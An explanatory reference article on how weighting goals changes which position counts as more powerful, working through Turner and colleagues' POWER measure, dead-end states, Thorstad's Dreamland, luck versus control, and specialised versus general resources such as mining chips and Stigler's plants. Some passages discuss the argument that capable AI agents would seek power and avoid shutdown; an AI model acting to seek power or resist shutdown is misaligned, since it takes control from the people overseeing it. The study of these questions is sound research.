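# When a change in the weighting of goals changes which position is more powerful

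## What does it mean to say that one position gives more power than another?

Power, on one common understanding, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power because they can use it for many different goals, and a prisoner has little power because a locked cell prevents them from achieving most goals. Philosophers call this the dispositional view, since it treats power as a capacity that someone has whether or not they use it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) took this view from the philosopher Sattarov and gave it a mathematical form, to ask whether capable artificial agents would tend to seek power. Their measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could do from a given situation across many goals. The average depends on how the goals are weighted, and for some pairs of situations, changing the weights changes which one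 counts as more powerful.

People also use the word for power over other people. Abizadeh (2021), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, contrasts this conception with one on which power is fundamentally the capacity to bring about outcomes, and argues that an agent's social power consists in a relation between the agent and outcomes. Turner noted in an interview with the podcast AXRP that the French *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able to" and the noun "power". One kind of power can exist entirely without the other. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each of them has total power over the pizza, and nobody has less of it because the others have it too. When power means the capacity to bring about outcomes, saying that one situation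 gives more power than another compares what an agent could do from each, whether or not anyone else loses by it.

It is less obvious whose goals should count. *Power and luck* discusses the political theorist Brian Barry's definition, on which a person's power is the ability to change outcomes in the direction that person desires. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts that definitions of this kind are coherent but points out that, under them, someone who does not know an agent's ends will not know what power looks like for that agent. Tarsney wants a notion that helps to predict agents whose goals nobody knows, so he argues that power should not depend on an agent's particular goals. That means looking at many goals together, but one situation may be better for some goals and worse for others, and the phrase "a range of goals" does not specify how to trade them off.

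Two situations can be compared without weighing one goal against another when everything possible in one is also possible in the other. Tarsney thinks that real choices are rarely if ever like this, because most actions rule out something that another action would have left possible. He also proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose, unless one knows something substantive about where the goals come from. A complete ranking therefore has to include a judgement about goals.

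### Option sets and the best reachable score

A *position* is an agent's situation, consisting of what it has and what it can do from there. An *outcome* is one way things can turn out, described in as much detail as the case needs. A *goal* scores each outcome from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A position's *option set* contains every outcome, or every probability distribution over outcomes, that the agent can bring about from there. A *weighting* gives each goal a share that determines how much it counts when comparing positions, and the shares sum to 1.

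Gallow objects to treating more options as more power, because a longer menu takes more deliberation and may provoke resentment in people with shorter ones. These drawbacks are real, but they belong in the description of the outcomes, which should be as detailed as the case needs. Getting a meal after an hour with the menu is a different outcome from getting the same meal at once, so the longer menu does not offer every outcome that the shorter one does.

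Suppose there are two positions, A and B, and two goals. From each position the agent can bring about two outcomes. (Worked figures without a named source are this reference's own arithmetic.)

| Position | Outcome within reach | Score on goal 1 | Score on goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| A | a2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | b1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | b2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

One position gives more power than another if the best score an agent can reach from it, averaged over the weighted goals, is higher. From position A, an agent with goal 1 picks outcome a1 and scores 0.9, while an agent with goal 2 picks a2 and scores 0.2. From position B, an agent scores 0.6 with either goal, though it needs a different outcome for each. With equal weights, A averages 0.55 and B averages 0.60, so B gives more power.

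The calculation takes the best choice for each goal and then averages over goals, because the agent chooses after its goal is settled. If the agent had to commit to one outcome before knowing its goal, its best plan at A would be a1, with an average of 0.45, and its best plan at B would be b2, with 0.40, so A would lead. B's advantage comes entirely from the agent's freedom to choose according to the goal it turns out to have.

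Economists had studied this kind of freedom decades earlier. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who picks a set of opportunities now and a single object from it later. Such a person finds a set at least as good as any of its subsets, and may strictly prefer two sets together to either alone. B fits this pattern, since b1 alone averages 0.35, b2 alone 0.40, and the pair 0.60. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the analysis and showed that a person who ranks such sets in a suitably coherent way acts as if she had beliefs about which preferences she might later hold, and these beliefs serve as a weighting.

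The shares in a weighting can therefore mean different things. In the economists' models they are a person's beliefs about her own future tastes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats the shares in POWER as credences, or degrees of belief, about which goal an agent has. They could also express how important the person making the comparison thinks each goal is. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but evidence about which goal an agent has need not justify a view of how much each goal matters. Thorstad, who is sceptical of arguments from power-seeking to catastrophe, cautions that an agent that improves its position in this sense may be getting better placed to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

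### The break-even weight

If goal 1 has weight w and goal 2 has weight 1 − w, position A averages 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w, while position B averages 0.6 whatever w is. The two tie when 0.7w = 0.4, so w = 4/7, or about 0.57. A gives more power above that weight, and B gives more below it. Changing w doesn't change what an agent can do at either position. A change in the weights that changes the ranking is a *reversal*, and the weight at which the positions tie is the *break-even weight*.

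The same calculation works for any two positions. Sort the goals into those on which A scores higher and those on which B scores at least as high. Let a be A's average lead on its own favoured goals and b be B's average lead on the rest. If the goals that favour A carry a total share w, then A's overall lead is

wa − (1 − w)b

and this is zero when

w = b/(a + b).

In the example, a is 0.3 and b is 0.4, so the threshold is 0.4/0.7, or 4/7 again. A needs more than half the weight because its lead is smaller than B's. If A's lead on goal 1 were only 0.1, it would need more than 0.8. If A led by 0.5 on its goals and trailed by 0.05 on the others, it would need more than 1/11. When b is zero and a is not, A leads whenever its goals have any weight, and no weighting puts B ahead.

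With more than two goals, a and b are themselves weighted averages, so the break-even weight can change even when the total weight on each side stays the same. Suppose A also leads by 0.1 on a third goal. If goal 1 has three times the weight of goal 3, A's average lead on the two is 0.25 and its break-even weight is about 0.62. If the proportions are reversed, the average lead falls to 0.15 and the break-even weight rises to about 0.73. Calculating a break-even weight for a group of goals therefore requires first deciding how to weight the goals within it.

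### The choice of scale is already a weighting

Weighting the goals equally still involves a judgement about how much each one counts, because that also depends on the scale used to score it. Suppose goal 2 is to harvest as much grain as possible, and the worst and best harvests under consideration are 0 and 100 tonnes. An agent at A can harvest 20 tonnes and an agent at B can harvest 60, which gives the scores of 0.2 and 0.6. If the best harvest is then revised to 200 tonnes, because that much could be grown on land neither agent can reach, the scores on goal 2 drop to 0.1 and 0.3. With equal weights, A's average falls from 0.55 to 0.50 and B's from 0.60 to 0.45, so A now ranks above B even though neither agent's possible harvest has changed.

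Doubling the scale of goal 1 or halving the scale of goal 2 has the same effect as raising goal 1's share from 1/2 to 2/3. In general, multiplying every score on goal 1 by a factor k turns a share w into an effective share of kw/(kw + 1 − w). This is because the share and the size of the lead appear only as a product in the formula for A's lead, so a larger lead can have the same effect as a larger share. Adding a constant to every score on a goal doesn't change A's lead, since both positions gain equally.

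Economists met the same problem when they tried to recover beliefs from choices. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, observes that earlier models of choice among menus cannot separate tastes from beliefs. A person who thinks a future taste unlikely but expects to hold it strongly will rank menus just like a person who thinks it likely but expects to hold it mildly. Sadowski (2013) describes this as the standard indeterminacy of models in which utility depends on the state of the world. So in comparisons of power, "equal weights" has no meaning until the scale of each goal's utility is fixed.

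Tarsney sets utilities between 0 and 1 "without loss of generality". This is right for his purposes, because he asks which of two positions a given agent would choose, and rescaling one agent's utilities never changes that agent's choices. The assumption loses generality only when someone averages scores across different goals.

Counting how many goals favour each position can't replace averaging, because most goals can favour the position with less power. Turner's post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* describes a person who can go to college and then enter one of two careers, or go to trade school for a third career, with college still open afterwards. Trade school gives more power, since all three careers remain possible. If career scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the person is patient enough to ignore the delay, the average best score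 is 3/4 from trade school and 2/3 from college. Yet for two goals in three, the best career is one of the two that college leads to, so the person goes there directly.

The way a measure combines scores can also change the ranking, even when every goal formally counts the same. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure of a human's power for use by an AI system. The names of the goals make no difference to the measure, which raises the person's chance of attaining each goal to some positive exponent, adds the results, and takes the logarithm in base 2. A person who can be sure of any one of eight goals has three bits of power. The exponent can change which of two positions ranks higher, though the logarithm cannot. If the scores of A and B are chances of success, the totals before taking the logarithm are 1.1 for A and 1.2 for B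 with an exponent of 1, and 0.85 and 0.72 with an exponent of 2. A ranks higher in the second case because squaring favours a near-certain success over two middling ones.

### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues work with agents that act over time. Their setting is the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves step by step among a finite list of states and the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and the action taken. A goal gives each state a reward, and an outcome is a whole course of states. For a state s, the measure is

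POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals R of (V*(s, γ) − R(s)).

The weighting enters through the word "average", and the rest of the formula works out the best reachable score for each goal.

The *discount rate* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts for with each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward one step ahead counts for 0.9 of a reward now, and a reward two steps ahead counts for 0.81. An agent is patient when γ is near 1 and cares about little beyond the next step when γ is near 0. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do in each state. V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total that the agent can collect under goal R when it starts from s and follows the best policy for that goal. Each goal has its own best policy, just as the agent at B chose b1 for one goal and b2 for the other.

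R(s) is the reward for the state the agent already occupies. Turner and colleagues subtract it because the agent has no control over being there, and the subtraction can change how states rank. For example, when γ is 0.5, all future steps together count as much as the present one. Suppose state X has an average present reward of 0.9 and an average best future reward of 0.5 per step, while state Y has 0.2 now and 0.8 per step later. X leads by 1.4 to 1.0 before the subtraction, but Y leads by 0.8 to 0.5 after it, which seems the right ranking of how much control each state gives over what happens next.

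The same reasoning could go further than Turner and colleagues take it. Barry's article on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky separates power from the luck of getting what one wants anyway. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) sets out the related worry that some notions of power confuse it with prospects for success. POWER excludes present luck but still counts future luck. If good weather added 0.1 to every score at A, whatever the agent did there, A would average 0.65 under equal weights and overtake B, although the agent could do nothing new.

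The remaining factor, (1 − γ)/γ, divides by the sum of the weights on the future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). This turns the total into an average reward per future step, which lies between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards do. Without the factor, the totals would grow without limit as γ approached 1. For an agent stuck forever in one state with an average reward of 1/2, the total value is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, while POWER is 1/2 in both cases. The factor does not affect which of two states ranks higher at the same discount rate.

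Turner and colleagues compute POWER for three small cases, drawing each state's reward independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has POWER of 1/2, the average of one such draw. Where the agent can stay put or move for good to a neighbouring state, POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. In the third case, the agent can visit a neighbouring state but must return at once. It can get the better of the two rewards on every odd step but must take its home state's reward on every even step, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 for a very impatient agent and falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the forced returns matter more to a patient agent. This ranking of the three states holds when rewards are spread evenly, but POWER depends on the distribution of goals, as Turner and colleagues point out.

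## Can a dead end count as the most powerful position?

The ranking of those three states assumed that scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under some other weightings, a state that the agent can never leave has more POWER than a state with choices, and sometimes has the maximum possible.

### The end state and the right-hand room

Turner and colleagues show this in an environment of eight states. The agent starts in a central state and can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or go to an end state that leads only back to itself. It cannot return from either room. Past its entrance, the right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either forever or move between them. The left-hand room has the same layout, except that the agent cannot stay in one of the two states for two steps in a row.

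On the even spread, as before, the end state has POWER of 1/2, compared with 2/3 for one of the two inner states on the right.

Now suppose all the weight is on one goal, which scores the end state 1 and everything else 0. An agent in the end state collects the top score on every future step, so its POWER is 1. An agent in the right-hand room can never reach the end state, so its POWER is 0. Turner and colleagues use this case to show that "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution". Subtracting the present reward does not change the result, because it removes only the current step's reward and the agent stays in the end state on all later steps.

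The central state also has POWER of 1 under this weighting, since an agent there can move to the end state on the next step. For the same reason, it never has less POWER than the end state, whatever the goals are. A dead end can therefore tie for the most POWER with the positions that lead directly to it, but it can only have more POWER than positions from which an agent can't be sure of reaching it on the next step.

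### How much weight the reversal takes

Suppose the single goal gets a share p of the weight and the even spread gets the rest. The end state has POWER of p + (1 − p)/2, and the right-hand state has 2(1 − p)/3. They tie at p = 1/7, where both have 4/7. The break-even formula gives the same answer, because the end state leads by 1 on the single goal and trails by 1/6 on the even spread. None of these figures depends on the discount rate.

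In the left-hand room, where the agent can stay, POWER falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient. Its lead over the end state shrinks from 1/6 towards 1/12, and the break-even weight falls from 1/7 towards 1/13.

The end state can become as powerful as the right-hand state while most of the weight is still on goals that score the right-hand state higher. One in three of the evenly spread goals scores the end state highest of the three states involved, so at the break-even point the goals that favour the end state have 1/7 + (6/7 × 1/3) = 3/7 of the weight. This minority is enough because the end state has such a large lead on the single goal. On the evenly spread goals, it leads by an average of only 1/4 where it is ahead and trails by an average of 3/8 where it is behind.

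A rival with more options is harder to overtake. If an agent can settle for good in any of n states on the next step, and their scores are independent and evenly spread, its best score averages n/(n + 1). Its lead over the end state is then (n − 1)/(2(n + 1)), and the break-even weight is

p = (n − 1)/(3n + 1).

| Options open to the rival | Rival's POWER, even spread | Break-even weight on the end state's goal |
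|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.290 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.329 |

The break-even weight on the end state's own goal stays below 1/3, however many options the rival has. On the evenly spread goals, the end state averages 1/2, because its one score is as likely to be high as low. The rival's average is always below the perfect score of 1, so it leads by less than 1/2 on these goals. On its own goal, the end state leads by 1. A lead of 1 on a third of the weight would exactly balance a lead of 1/2 on the other two thirds. Since the rival's lead is smaller than 1/2, the end state needs less than a third of the weight to break even.

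This limit depends on how the other goals are scored. Suppose each of them rewards only one particular state, and they are divided equally among the end state and the rival's n options. Every goal then gives one side a lead of 1, so the end state needs half of the total weight to draw level. However the other goals are spread, it never needs more than half, as long as the single goal gives the rival nothing.

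The break-even weight can be higher if the goal that favours the end state also gives the rival's options a positive score. Thorstad's example goal scores the end state 3, the two inner states on the left 2 each, the two on the right 1 each, and everything else 0. Dividing by 3 puts these scores on the usual scale, and the end state then leads the right-hand state by 2/3 instead of 1. This raises the break-even weight from 1/7 to 1/5. If the rival's options all score 1/3 on this goal, the break-even weight approaches 3/7 as the number of those options grows.

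A reversal can also happen without a lump of weight on one goal. The end state overtakes the right-hand state if its score averages more than 2/3 across goals while the scores on the right stay evenly spread. With ten options on the right, its score would have to average more than 10/11.

### Dead ends that suit one task

In Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Turner and colleagues treat "game over" as an end state that shows the final arrangement of the maze. In their example, the player dies at once by going left but can still reach thousands of different lasting outcomes by going another way. A player who dies later leaves a different arrangement, so this final screen can be reached only by dying now. Only a goal like "finish with exactly this screen" would favour it, and the game's usual scoring gives no reason to want it. If staying alive offered a thousand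 lasting outcomes, and the player cared little about delay, that one goal would need about a third of all the weight for the dead end to count as more powerful.

Some scoring rules favour a quick death. James Madison University's *Project 3*, a programming exercise for students, uses a version of Pac-Man with a constant penalty for living. When the student's program calculates that death is unavoidable, it sends Pac-Man towards the closest ghost to end the game quickly. If Pac-Man loses one point for each step he is alive and nothing after the game ends, he loses one point by dying on the next step and ten by holding out for ten steps. "Game over" is then better than any other position he could be in during those ten steps. According to the instructions, rushing the ghost is sometimes a mistake, because the program plans for the worst possible moves by the ghosts and some ghosts move at random.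 If Pac-Man has a real chance of escape, he may still win, and the case for "game over" is weaker.

Suppose one guard robot is bolted to the floor in front of a vault, and another can move freely among ten rooms in a wing with no route to the vault. The bolted robot is in a dead end, but it has more POWER if the goal "stand in front of the vault" has more than 9/31 (about 0.29) of the weight and the rest is spread evenly.

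This changes if the free robot can get to the vault. If it arrives on the third step and the discount rate is 0.9, it scores 0.81 on the guarding goal. The bolted robot's lead on that goal falls from 1 to 0.19, and the break-even weight rises to about 0.69. As the discount rate approaches 1, the lead shrinks towards zero and the break-even weight approaches 1. Being unable to leave adds nothing to the bolted robot's score, which is higher on the guarding goal only because the free robot arrives later.

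Turner and colleagues distinguish a robot idling in the middle of a room from one that has been shut down. The idle robot could stay where it is forever, but it could also leave, so its position has all the options of the room around it.

### A dead end with room inside

The end state has only one outcome because the model describes it as a single state. Thorstad replaces it with a network of states he calls Dreamland. Every state in Dreamland leads directly to every other, none leads out, and only harmless things happen there, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has three states and the agent can also stay in any of them. If the states' scores are independent and evenly spread, Dreamland has POWER of 3/4, so it ranks above the right-hand state even without a special goal that favors it.

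If every goal scores the three Dreamland states alike, Dreamland's POWER drops back to 1/2. The agent has the same options as before, but the weight has moved from goals that distinguish between counting one flock of sheep and counting another to goals that don't. If a share q of the weight is on goals that distinguish between flocks, Dreamland's POWER is 1/2 + q/4, which equals the right-hand state's at q = 2/3. With ten states inside Dreamland, the two tie when q is about 0.41, and the q needed for a tie approaches 1/3 as the number of states grows.

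Thorstad uses the Dreamland example against the argument that capable agents will tend to avoid being shut down. If such agents would willingly enter Dreamland, designers could remove the danger by building it. If they would refuse because its states are all so similar, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which undermines the argument that they will avoid shutdown because it is a single end state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would not be fooled by Dreamland. If that reply is right, describing a dead end in finer detail adds power only for goals to which the differences matter.

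### Luck and control

Barry's distinction between power and luck bears on all these reversals. An agent in the end state gets a perfect score on the single goal, but nothing it does affects that score. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses the distinction to object to POWER. He requires a measure of power to track "steering, not luck", and objects that a state can have high POWER just because its rewards are high whatever the agent does.

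Oberman considers an AI system that can only give advice, and one of his examples shows how a person can get good results without having much control. In each round, the person can do a worthwhile task, which scores 1, or an easy alternative, which scores 0. Suppose they simply follow the advice 0.6 of the time, and the advisor always recommends the worthwhile task. The person scores 1 in every round, but if the advisor began recommending the easy alternative, the most they could guarantee would be an average of 0.4 per round. If they followed the advice all the time, their own choices would make no difference, but they would still score 1 in every round as long as the advisor kept recommending the worthwhile task.

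Whether this counts against POWER depends on what POWER is for. An agent with the single goal would go from the central state to the end state rather than the right-hand room, and the best reachable score predicts this correctly. Luck matters to an agent choosing where to be. But Turner and colleagues meant their formula to measure control over the future, and by that standard the end state should not rank first.

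They raise a related problem using a lottery. Someone who buys a ticket could have picked the winning one, so some policy wins, but it seems wrong to say that this person has the power to win. In their model, an agent picks from an astronomically large number of actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another. In a second state, all but two of the actions lead to the same ending, and those two each lead to a different ending. If the reward for each ending is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the standard formula gives the second state more POWER, 3/4 compared with 2/3, because it has three endings instead of two. But an agent that does not know which two actions are special will in practice always get the common ending. If POWER is calculated from the best policy the agent knows about instead of the best policy that exists, the second state's POWER drops to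 1/2, the same as a dead end's.

Some other measures avoid luck by ignoring how good the outcomes are. Empowerment, an older measure from information theory, captures how much an agent's actions can affect what it observes a fixed number of steps later. In a world without chance, it equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in that many steps, so a dead end always gets 0. The bit-counting measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* also gives 0 to a person who can be sure of attaining only one goal. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary number of steps, and that in some environments it alternates depending on whether that number is odd or even. Oberman objects that empowerment has no connection to what a person could attain by their own standards.

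Tarsney compares positions only by what is possible from each, which also leaves out quality. This comparison puts the central state above the end state, but it cannot rank the end state against the right-hand state, because the outcomes possible from each are not possible from the other.

### Subtracting the average result

A simple repair keeps the scores but removes the luck. For each goal, it takes the best score the agent can reach from a state and subtracts the average score of everything the agent could bring about from there, then averages over goals as before. The end state has only one possible outcome, so its best and average scores are equal and it gets 0 under every weighting. The right-hand state gets 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 on the even spread and 0 on the single goal, or (1 − p)/6 overall. It scores higher than the end state for every p below 1 and ties when p is 1, so the ranking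 no longer reverses.

Other reversals remain after the subtraction. Positions A and B from the first example had a break-even weight of 4/7 on goal 1. After the subtraction, A gets 0.3 on goal 1 and 0.1 on goal 2, B gets 0.2 and 0.25, and the break-even weight is 3/5. The good weather that added 0.1 to every score at A no longer makes a difference, because it raises the best score and the average score equally.

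The repaired measure can't be used to predict which position an agent would choose. Suppose that every choice in one position scores 0.95, whatever the goal. The best choice is no better than the average, so the position gets 0, the same as a locked cell. A position that offers a choice between 0.2 and 0 gets 0.1 and ranks higher, even though any agent would rather be in the first position.

Subtracting the average from the best score also gives odd results when options are added. If two options score 1 and 0 under a goal, the result is 0.5. Adding a third option that scores 1 raises the average to 2/3 and cuts the result to 1/3, although the agent has lost nothing. This drop breaks Kreps's principle that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets. Adding an option that scores 0 instead raises the result to 2/3, although the agent would never pick it. The average also depends on what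 counts as one option. In the lottery example, if only one of the two rare endings satisfies a goal, the result is almost 1 when the average runs over actions and 2/3 when it runs over endings.

Subtracting the worst score instead of the average would fix the problem with added options, since adding options can never bring the best and worst scores closer together. The end state would still get 0. But the position where everything scores 0.95 would jump from 0 to 0.95 if someone installed a button there that ruined everything. Oberman accepts a similar result when he measures the advisor by how far it can move events from the course they would take without it. That measure counts the capacity to do harm as much as the capacity to help, which he thinks is correct for measuring a threat.

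## When does a specialised resource give more power than a general-purpose one?

The end state scored highest on its one goal even though an agent there could do nothing. A specialised tool can also give the highest score on a single goal, but its owner gets that score by using it. Suppose two positions differ only in the tool the agent holds. The specialised tool scores 1.0 on the task it fits and 0.1 on every other task, while the general-purpose tool scores 0.6 on all of them. Each goal is to do one of these tasks as well as possible.

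The specialised tool leads by 0.4 on its own task and trails by 0.5 on the others. If its task has weight w, the two positions tie at

w = 0.5/(0.4 + 0.5) = 5/9,

or about 0.56. At a weight of 0.7 the specialised tool averages 0.73, and at 0.4 it averages 0.46. The general tool averages 0.6 under every weighting. If the agent keeps its tool for good and can use it at every later step, these averages are also its POWER in the sense of Turner and colleagues, at any discount rate.

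When all tasks count equally, the general tool has the higher average if there are two or more tasks. It averages 0.6, while the specialised tool averages 0.55 over two tasks and 0.19 over ten. An agent with both tools would score 1.0 on one task and 0.6 on the rest, so it would rank at least as high as an agent with either tool alone, whatever the weights. The choice between the tools matters only when price or something else prevents an agent from having both.

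### How far the break-even weight moves

Suppose the general tool still scores 0.6 on the other tasks but scores h on the specialist's own task, and the specialised tool scores r everywhere else. The break-even weight is then

w = (0.6 − r)/((1 − h) + (0.6 − r)).

| General tool's score on the specialist's task (h) | Break-even weight when r = 0.1 | Break-even weight when r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.833 | 0.857 |
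| 0.6 | 0.556 | 0.600 |
| 0.3 | 0.417 | 0.462 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.375 |

Further down the table, the specialist's advantage grows and the weight required for the specialised tool to give more power falls. In the middle column, that weight never falls below 1/3, because scores must stay between 0 and 1. Once the general tool is useless for the specialist's task, making the specialised tool better at it doesn't lower the weight any further.

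Making the specialised tool useless on every other task raises the break-even weight by less than 0.05 in every row, because it was already far behind on those tasks. If the general tool scores g on every task and the specialised tool scores 1 on its own task and 0 on the rest, the break-even weight is g. A general tool that comes within a tenth of the best score on every task therefore loses only when the specialised tool's task has more than 0.9 of the weight.

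### A mining chip and a graphics card

Bitcoin miners earn money by guessing numbers until one of them gives a suitable result. They test each guess by putting it through SHA-256 twice. SHA-256 is a function that turns any piece of data into a string of 256 bits. Mining machines contain chips that do only this calculation.

According to Hashrate Index's *Hardware Overview*, Bitmain launched the Antminer S21 XP in June 2024 as its most efficient air-cooled miner, rated at 270 trillion guesses per second. Million Miner's shop page *antminer s21 xp 270th* offered it for $4,051 in April 2026, enough to buy two Nvidia RTX 5090s, which are general-purpose graphics cards, at their launch price of $1,999 each.

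In a benchmark with the password-recovery program Hashcat, one RTX 5090 computed about 27 billion SHA-256 hashes per second. Each mining guess takes two hashes, so a pair of cards could test about 27 billion guesses per second, and the miner is about 10,000 times faster than that. Shops have often charged more than the launch price for the card, but no plausible price would make up the difference.

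A general-purpose chip gives more power for every other task. Notebookcheck describes mining chips as extremely efficient at one task and unusable for any other. The RTX 5090 is good for gaming, AI and password cracking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 can crack an 8-digit passcode in just 3 hours*.

Suppose the better of the two purchases scores 1 on each task. The miner scores 1 on mining and 0 on everything else, while the cards score 0.0001 on mining and 1 on everything else. The break-even weight on mining is almost exactly 1/2. If the miner were only ten times faster than the cards, the break-even weight would be about 0.53, so making it another thousand times faster lowers that weight by less than 0.03.

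The result is very different if each task is scored relative to what the two cards can do. The cards then score 1 on every task and the miner scores 10,000 on mining, so the break-even weight is 1/10,000. This is the earlier problem of scale in an extreme form, and the answer depends on what extra hashes are worth for the goal in question. Someone who wants as much bitcoin as possible can expect 10,000 times the income from 10,000 times as many guesses. For other goals, extra speed soon stops helping. Tom's Hardware reports that twelve RTX 5090s together can break simple eight-character passwords in under 15 minutes. Someone who needs one such password today gains nothing from a faster machine.

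The miner's score on other tasks may also be higher than 0, since its owner can spend the bitcoin. Million Miner estimated that it would earn $11.45 a day and use $7.00 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, leaving $4.45. If that money bought 0.3 of what the cards could do on the other tasks, the break-even weight would fall from 0.50 to about 0.41. If electricity cost more than about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, the income would not cover the bill and the miner would lose this advantage.

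### A chip that runs one language model

Some chips for running AI models are nearly as specialised as a miner. The HC1, made by the company Taalas, has a single language model built into its circuits: Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per second for each user. *Taalas HC1*, an article by a contractor for the company, gives about 2,000 on the same model for hardware from Cerebras and about 600 for hardware from Groq, two firms whose chips can run many different models.

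CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) adds that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as the Cerebras chip and uses a tenth of the power. Its owner can change how much text the model takes in at once and fine-tune it by adding small sets of parameters, but can't replace the model. The speed and cost comparisons need some caution because Taalas measured the HC1's speed itself, and the cost of building a chip is not the price a buyer pays.

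If the HC1 scores 1 for speed on Llama 3.1 8B, the Cerebras chip scores about 0.12. If the Cerebras chip scores 1 on all other models and the HC1 scores 0, the break-even weight on Llama 3.1 8B is about 0.53. The contractor also writes that Taalas stored the model's numbers at low precision to fit them on the chip, which clearly reduced the quality of its answers. If this lowers the HC1's score on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.8, the break-even weight rises to about 0.59.

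Even 600 tokens per second is far faster than someone chatting with the model can read, so the HC1's extra speed doesn't help for chatting, and the chip loses some quality. It leads on goals such as running a long chain of automated steps, where each step has to wait for the one before. The weight on running Llama 3.1 8B is also likely to shrink over the chip's life, as better small models replace that model.

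### Stigler's two plants

The economist George Stigler analysed a similar choice in his 1939 article "Production and Distribution in the Short Run", and Lev (1984) sets out the argument in *The Role of Flexibility in the Design, Acquisition, and Use*. A firm must choose one plant to keep for many periods. It knows in advance how much it must produce in each period and wants to minimise total cost. One plant is very cheap to run at a particular output, but its costs rise quickly as output moves away from that level. The other costs more at that output, but its costs rise more slowly.

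Suppose both plants have their lowest unit cost at 100 units a week. When output is d units above or below 100, each unit costs 10 + d²/100 at the specialised plant and 13 + d²/400 at the flexible one.

| Weekly output | Average weekly cost, specialised plant | Average weekly cost, flexible plant |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| 80 and 120 equally often | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 70 and 130 equally often | 1,900 | 1,525 |
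| 60 and 140 equally often | 2,600 | 1,700 |

Average output is 100 in every row, so only the spread of output changes which plant is cheaper. If output is distributed symmetrically around 100, the two plants cost the same on average when the standard deviation is 20 units.

The frequencies of the different outputs act as a weighting. If some weeks need 100 units and the rest are split evenly between 70 and 130, the specialised plant saves 300 in each 100-unit week and costs an extra 375 on average in the others. The plants tie when 100-unit weeks make up 5/9 of the total, as before. Because both plants' costs are in money, the firm can add them up without deciding how to compare the scale of one week with another.

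Stigler's conclusion depends on the two plants being cheapest at the same output. Lev shows that otherwise a wider spread in output can favour the less flexible plant. Suppose the specialised plant is cheapest at 140 units, at 10 a unit, and its unit cost rises as steeply as before on either side. The flexible plant is still cheapest at 100 units, but now at 26 a unit. At a steady 100 units a week, both plants cost 2,600. If output alternates between 80 and 120, the specialised plant averages 2,680 a week and the flexible one 2,700. The specialised plant costs more than the flexible one in the low weeks, but it saves more than that in the high weeks, when there are more units to save on.

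Lev also lets the firm design its own plant on a fixed budget. The firm chooses the output at which unit cost is lowest, what that lowest cost is, and how steeply unit cost rises on either side. As the required outputs spread more widely around the same average, the best plant has a higher minimum unit cost, reaches that minimum at a higher output, and has a unit cost that rises less steeply on either side. Designs range from completely specialised to completely flexible, and a small change in the expected outputs usually requires a small change in the plant.

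Hiebert (1989), in *Cost Flexibility and Price Dispersion*, shows that even when both plants are cheapest at the same output, demand can become more variable around the same average without making flexibility more valuable. Hiebert also shows that earlier results to the contrary relied on assuming a quadratic cost curve.

Flexibility is also worth less when a firm must decide before it knows what it needs. Lev's survey reports that the economist William Baumol gets the same result as Stigler for a firm that at first knows only how likely each output is, as long as it learns the required output before each production run. Studying changing prices, Clement Tisdell found that a flexible plant is less useful to a firm that still doesn't know the price when it produces. Such a firm must plan for the average price, at which a specialised plant does well.

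The same is true of the two tools. If the agent had to commit to one task before learning its goal, with the general tool it would choose the most heavily weighted task and average 0.6 times that weight. The specialised tool does better if its own task has the most weight, however small that weight is. For example, if its task has a weight of 0.3 and every other task has less, the specialised tool averages 0.30 and the general tool 0.18.

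Unlike Stigler's plants, which differ in how much they make, chips differ in what they can do. The Committee on Price Determination's *Costs And The Size Of Plants And Firms* (1943) treats the ability to switch products as a separate kind of flexibility, which a firm gets by using general-purpose machinery. Its extreme example of a plant without this flexibility is Ford's Model T factory, where one machine drilled holes of several sizes into the engine block from three directions at once. Ford gave up the ability to make other products cheaply in return for very low costs on the Model T.

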